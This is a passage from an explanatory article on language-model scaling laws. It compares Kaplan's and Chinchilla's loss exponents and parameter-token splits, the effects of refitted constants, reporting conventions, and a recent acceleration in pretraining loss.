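Developers also use scaling laws to forecast loss, and the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies disagreed on this too. Kaplan and colleagues found that the lowest achievable loss fell as C^−0.057, so ten times more compute lowered it by about 12 per cent. Chinchilla's formula implies a power law for L − E, the part of the loss above the irreducible loss E. This excess falls as C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β), which is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. At 0.178, ten times more compute removes about a third of the excess.

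### The missing offset

Kaplan's equation has no irreducible loss, or offset, so its predicted loss heads for zero as compute grows. In Chinchilla's formula the loss levels off at E. On a log-log plot of loss against compute, the curve therefore flattens, and the size of its slope is

γ × (L − E)/L

With the refitted constants, this is 0.097 at a loss of 4 nats, 0.049 at 2.5 nats and 0.014 at 1.97 nats, which is about the loss the formula predicts for the Chinchilla model. A power law without an offset can match only part of such a curve.

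Pearce and Song reused the 20 simulated models, counted only non-embedding compute, and fitted Kaplan's equation to the lowest loss at each compute budget. The loss exponent was 0.069 with the refitted constants and 0.066 with the original ones, fairly close to Kaplan's 0.057.

Their formula also explains why Kaplan's group saw a straight line. The refitted constants give the following local loss exponent at the best split.

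| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings left out | All parameters counted |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.064 | 0.136 |
| 1 million | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| 10 million | 0.078 | 0.107 |
| 100 million | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| 1 billion | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 10 billion | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 100 billion | 0.013 | 0.013 |

With all parameters counted, the exponent falls steadily and the curve bends. Kaplan's count understates compute most for the smallest models, which stretches the steep early part of the curve sideways and makes it shallower. With his count, the exponent barely changes between 100,000 and 100 million parameters. Pearce and Song suspect this is why Kaplan's group chose an equation without an offset.

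Excluding embeddings matters less here than it does for the allocation exponent. Averaged from 100,000 to 1 billion parameters, the slope is 0.093 with all parameters counted and 0.068 without embeddings, so most of the drop from 0.178 to 0.068 comes from leaving out the offset. The simulation also agrees less closely with Kaplan here. Kaplan's 0.057 is not corrected for batch size. The corrected figure, 0.050, is again the fairer comparison, and the simulated exponents are about a third higher than that.

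Kaplan's equation soon becomes inaccurate above a billion parameters. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.49 nats for a model of that size. If the loss kept falling from there as C^−0.057, it would drop below the irreducible loss of 1.82 nats at about 4 × 10^22 operations. GPT-3's training used nearly eight times as many. Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their trends would have to level off eventually.

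Porian and colleagues fitted an equation with an offset to their tuned runs and got an exponent near 0.1. They then trained a model with 901 million parameters using about 8 × 10^19 operations, and its loss of 2.943 nats matched the predicted trend. The test was fairly modest, since the compute budget was only about three times the largest in the fit. The same kind of equation extrapolated poorly from their other set-ups, so they suggest that a predictable loss curve may indicate good tuning.

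They also noticed that the loss curve from Kaplan's set-up nearly matched the one from their tuned set-up. The long warmup and large batches raised the loss at small budgets, while leaving out the head understated the compute, and the two errors almost cancelled.

An exponent of 0.1 is still well below Chinchilla's. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) obtained 0.093 with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). They point out that Hoffmann's group used a different tokenizer and different text. Loss exponents from different studies are therefore hard to compare even when both equations have an offset.

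### The cost of Kaplan's rule

The Chinchilla model used 5.88 × 10^23 operations. Kaplan's adjusted rule for the best model size is

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C/(8.64 × 10^19))^0.73

For Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's rule gives 816 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for 120 billion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. It predicts a loss of 2.037 nats for Kaplan's split and 1.974 for its own. The excess over the irreducible loss is 40 per cent larger with Kaplan's split, although the difference in total loss is small. With the best split, a developer could reach the loss from Kaplan's split using 6.6 times less compute.

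Actual models were less extreme. The last column below compares the compute each model used with the minimum needed to reach the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Compute used, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 518 billion | 1.6 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 730 billion | 2.0 times |
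| Largest model by early 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1,076 billion | 2.9 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 816 billion | 1.0 times |

Developers moved toward the split that Kaplan's group recommended but stopped well short of it. These figures are rough, especially for models that DeepMind did not train, because the formula describes loss on Chinchilla's text with Chinchilla's vocabulary. The factor of 6.6 is even rougher because Kaplan's split has only 0.15 tokens per parameter. Small differences in loss can still matter. The formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla only 0.026 nats apart, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

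### Counting the correction as progress

Gundlach and colleagues treat the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's as an improvement in algorithms. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments and extrapolations account for a factor of 3,360. Within that, the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the new split between parameters and tokens contributes a factor of 3.7 at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. On a logarithmic scale, the new split makes up about 16 per cent of the 3,360-fold reduction.

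Gundlach and colleagues got 3.7 by taking Chinchilla's formula as true and assuming that developers had previously followed Kaplan's rule exactly. They acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used, and the table above suggests that the assumption is too strong for the largest models. They also used rounded versions of the original constants. The refitted constants give 2.4 instead of 3.7, and 6.6 instead of about 14 at Chinchilla's budget.

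With the refitted constants, the two rules agree at about 9 × 10^18 operations, where both recommend a model of roughly 250 million parameters, a size within the range that Kaplan's group studied. Following the wrong exponent barely reduced efficiency there. The loss appeared only at larger budgets, where few groups could afford to check, so at least some of the later progress came from correcting the mistake.

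Gundlach and colleagues say that two 2025 forecasts, *AI 2027* (a scenario of rapid AI progress) and GATE (an economic model of automation), assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency at every level of compute. They argue that if the largest gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

### Good fits that extrapolate badly

Kaplan's exponent came from systematic error rather than noisy data. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the raw version, the fitted lines had an R² of 0.998 on OpenWebText2 and 0.999 on RefinedWeb, where 1 is a perfect fit. The 95 per cent confidence interval on RefinedWeb was 0.82 to 0.85. Their tuned set-up, which gave the Chinchilla exponent, had a slightly lower R² of 0.997. Confidence intervals like this cover random error, but the warmup and the parameter count shifted the points smoothly, so they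 still looked like a power law. At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's raw rule would give 3.8 trillion parameters and only 26 billion tokens.

Chinchilla's formula may have a similar weakness. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, so extra text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Videau and colleagues at Meta, in *Skaling*, examined 404 existing training runs and found that extra text helped larger models more. They changed the formula to

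L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. The fitted value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45, both on these runs and on their own. The additive formula had an R² of 0.992 on held-out runs within the range of their own grid, but its average error on three much larger runs was 5.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the new formula. On the other set, the two formulas were about equally accurate at the largest scale.

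The choice of formula also affects how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. When fits to the 404 existing runs are extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive formula gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, and the new one gives 20 to 40. Videau and colleagues describe the gap at frontier scale as 100-fold, although this example shows a little over tenfold. With the new formula, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows on those runs but rises on Meta's own.

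This does not weaken Pearce and Song's calculation much. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas predicted the loss about equally well. It is a better reason to distrust the additive formula at very lopsided splits, including the one Kaplan's rule would have required.

### Constants from someone else's runs

Refitting a scaling law can reverse the recommendations drawn from it. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended Chinchilla's formula to models that train on the same text several times. They concluded that developers with limited text should choose smaller models and repeat the text more often. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) attributed this recommendation to the formula's constants. Muennighoff's group had fitted the basic formula to data from the Chinchilla study and had used its own runs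 to fit only the terms for repetition.

Both groups had used the same public dataset but processed it differently. The borrowed constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation in the 29 runs without repetition, where the basic formula should have worked well. Refitted constants explained 99 per cent. A term meant to describe oversized models had been compensating for the borrowed constants' error. After the refit this term had practically no effect, and the law's predicted optimum shifted to larger models and fewer repetitions.

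Lovelace and colleagues also proposed a new law, with a penalty for overfitting, and trained the models that each law predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best model under their law had 2.2 billion parameters and made three passes through the text. Under Muennighoff's law, it had 950 million parameters and made seven passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.73, against 19.34 for the smaller one. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. This was the same kind of test as the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla, and a much stronger one than R².

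### What to report

Pearce and Song recommend that researchers count all parameters and all compute, and include an offset when they relate loss to compute. They argue for the offset on the grounds that a model has no context when it predicts the first token of a text. The best it can do is learn how often each token comes first, so some loss must remain however large the model is.

Researchers had not settled on a convention. According to Pearce and Song, the GPT-3 paper used an equation without an offset. Henighan and colleagues, who studied images and other kinds of data in 2020, included an offset but followed Kaplan's parameter count. Porian and colleagues add that the Henighan study also had the long warmup and that its results were roughly consistent with Kaplan's 0.73.

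Including an offset, E, for the loss floor improves the equation, but the fitted value of E is hard to interpret. Videau and colleagues found that their formula lowered E from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the others. None of the runs was large enough to approach the floor, so the data could not show whether loss stayed high because the floor was high or because the excess above it fell slowly.

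"All compute" is also ambiguous when a model has separate tables for input and output. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) used non-embedding parameters to set learning rates, added the head to calculate compute, and used all parameters to choose the number of tokens. Using three counts is reasonable because they serve different purposes and the paper defines each one. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer proposed a checklist for reporting such details in their 2025 survey of how researchers fit scaling laws.

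Pearce and Song also conclude that one fixed learning rate per model is enough to measure the allocation exponent. This does not hold for forecasting the loss. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss more at larger compute budgets, and seemed to make it fall faster with compute.

### When the recipe changes

A scaling law describes models that share an architecture, a training method and a mixture of text. It can predict how the loss will change when a developer trains such models with more compute, but not how it will change after a change to any of the three.

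Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, which evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

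Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead, because the excess loss shrinks as models improve and each multiple of compute removes a similar fraction of what is left. The compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, according to the figure Gundlach and colleagues use. To make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast with an unchanged recipe, compute would have to grow more than 20,000-fold a year. A sudden jump in compute might explain part of the acceleration, but the recipe has almost certainly changed too. More code in the training text could also have contributed, given how OpenAI measures the loss.

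Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. An old scaling curve may still be useful after such an improvement if the new recipe saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they removed several newer components from a transformer, which changed the loss exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. LSTMs had an exponent of 0.067, so the advantage of transformers grew with scale. Ferbach and colleagues found that training methods with similar performance on small models differed more on larger ones. A forecaster therefore needs runs at several sizes to tell whether a new recipe changes the slope.

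Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave out much of what people want to know about a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding successful answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this effect for open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity before this further training, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent).
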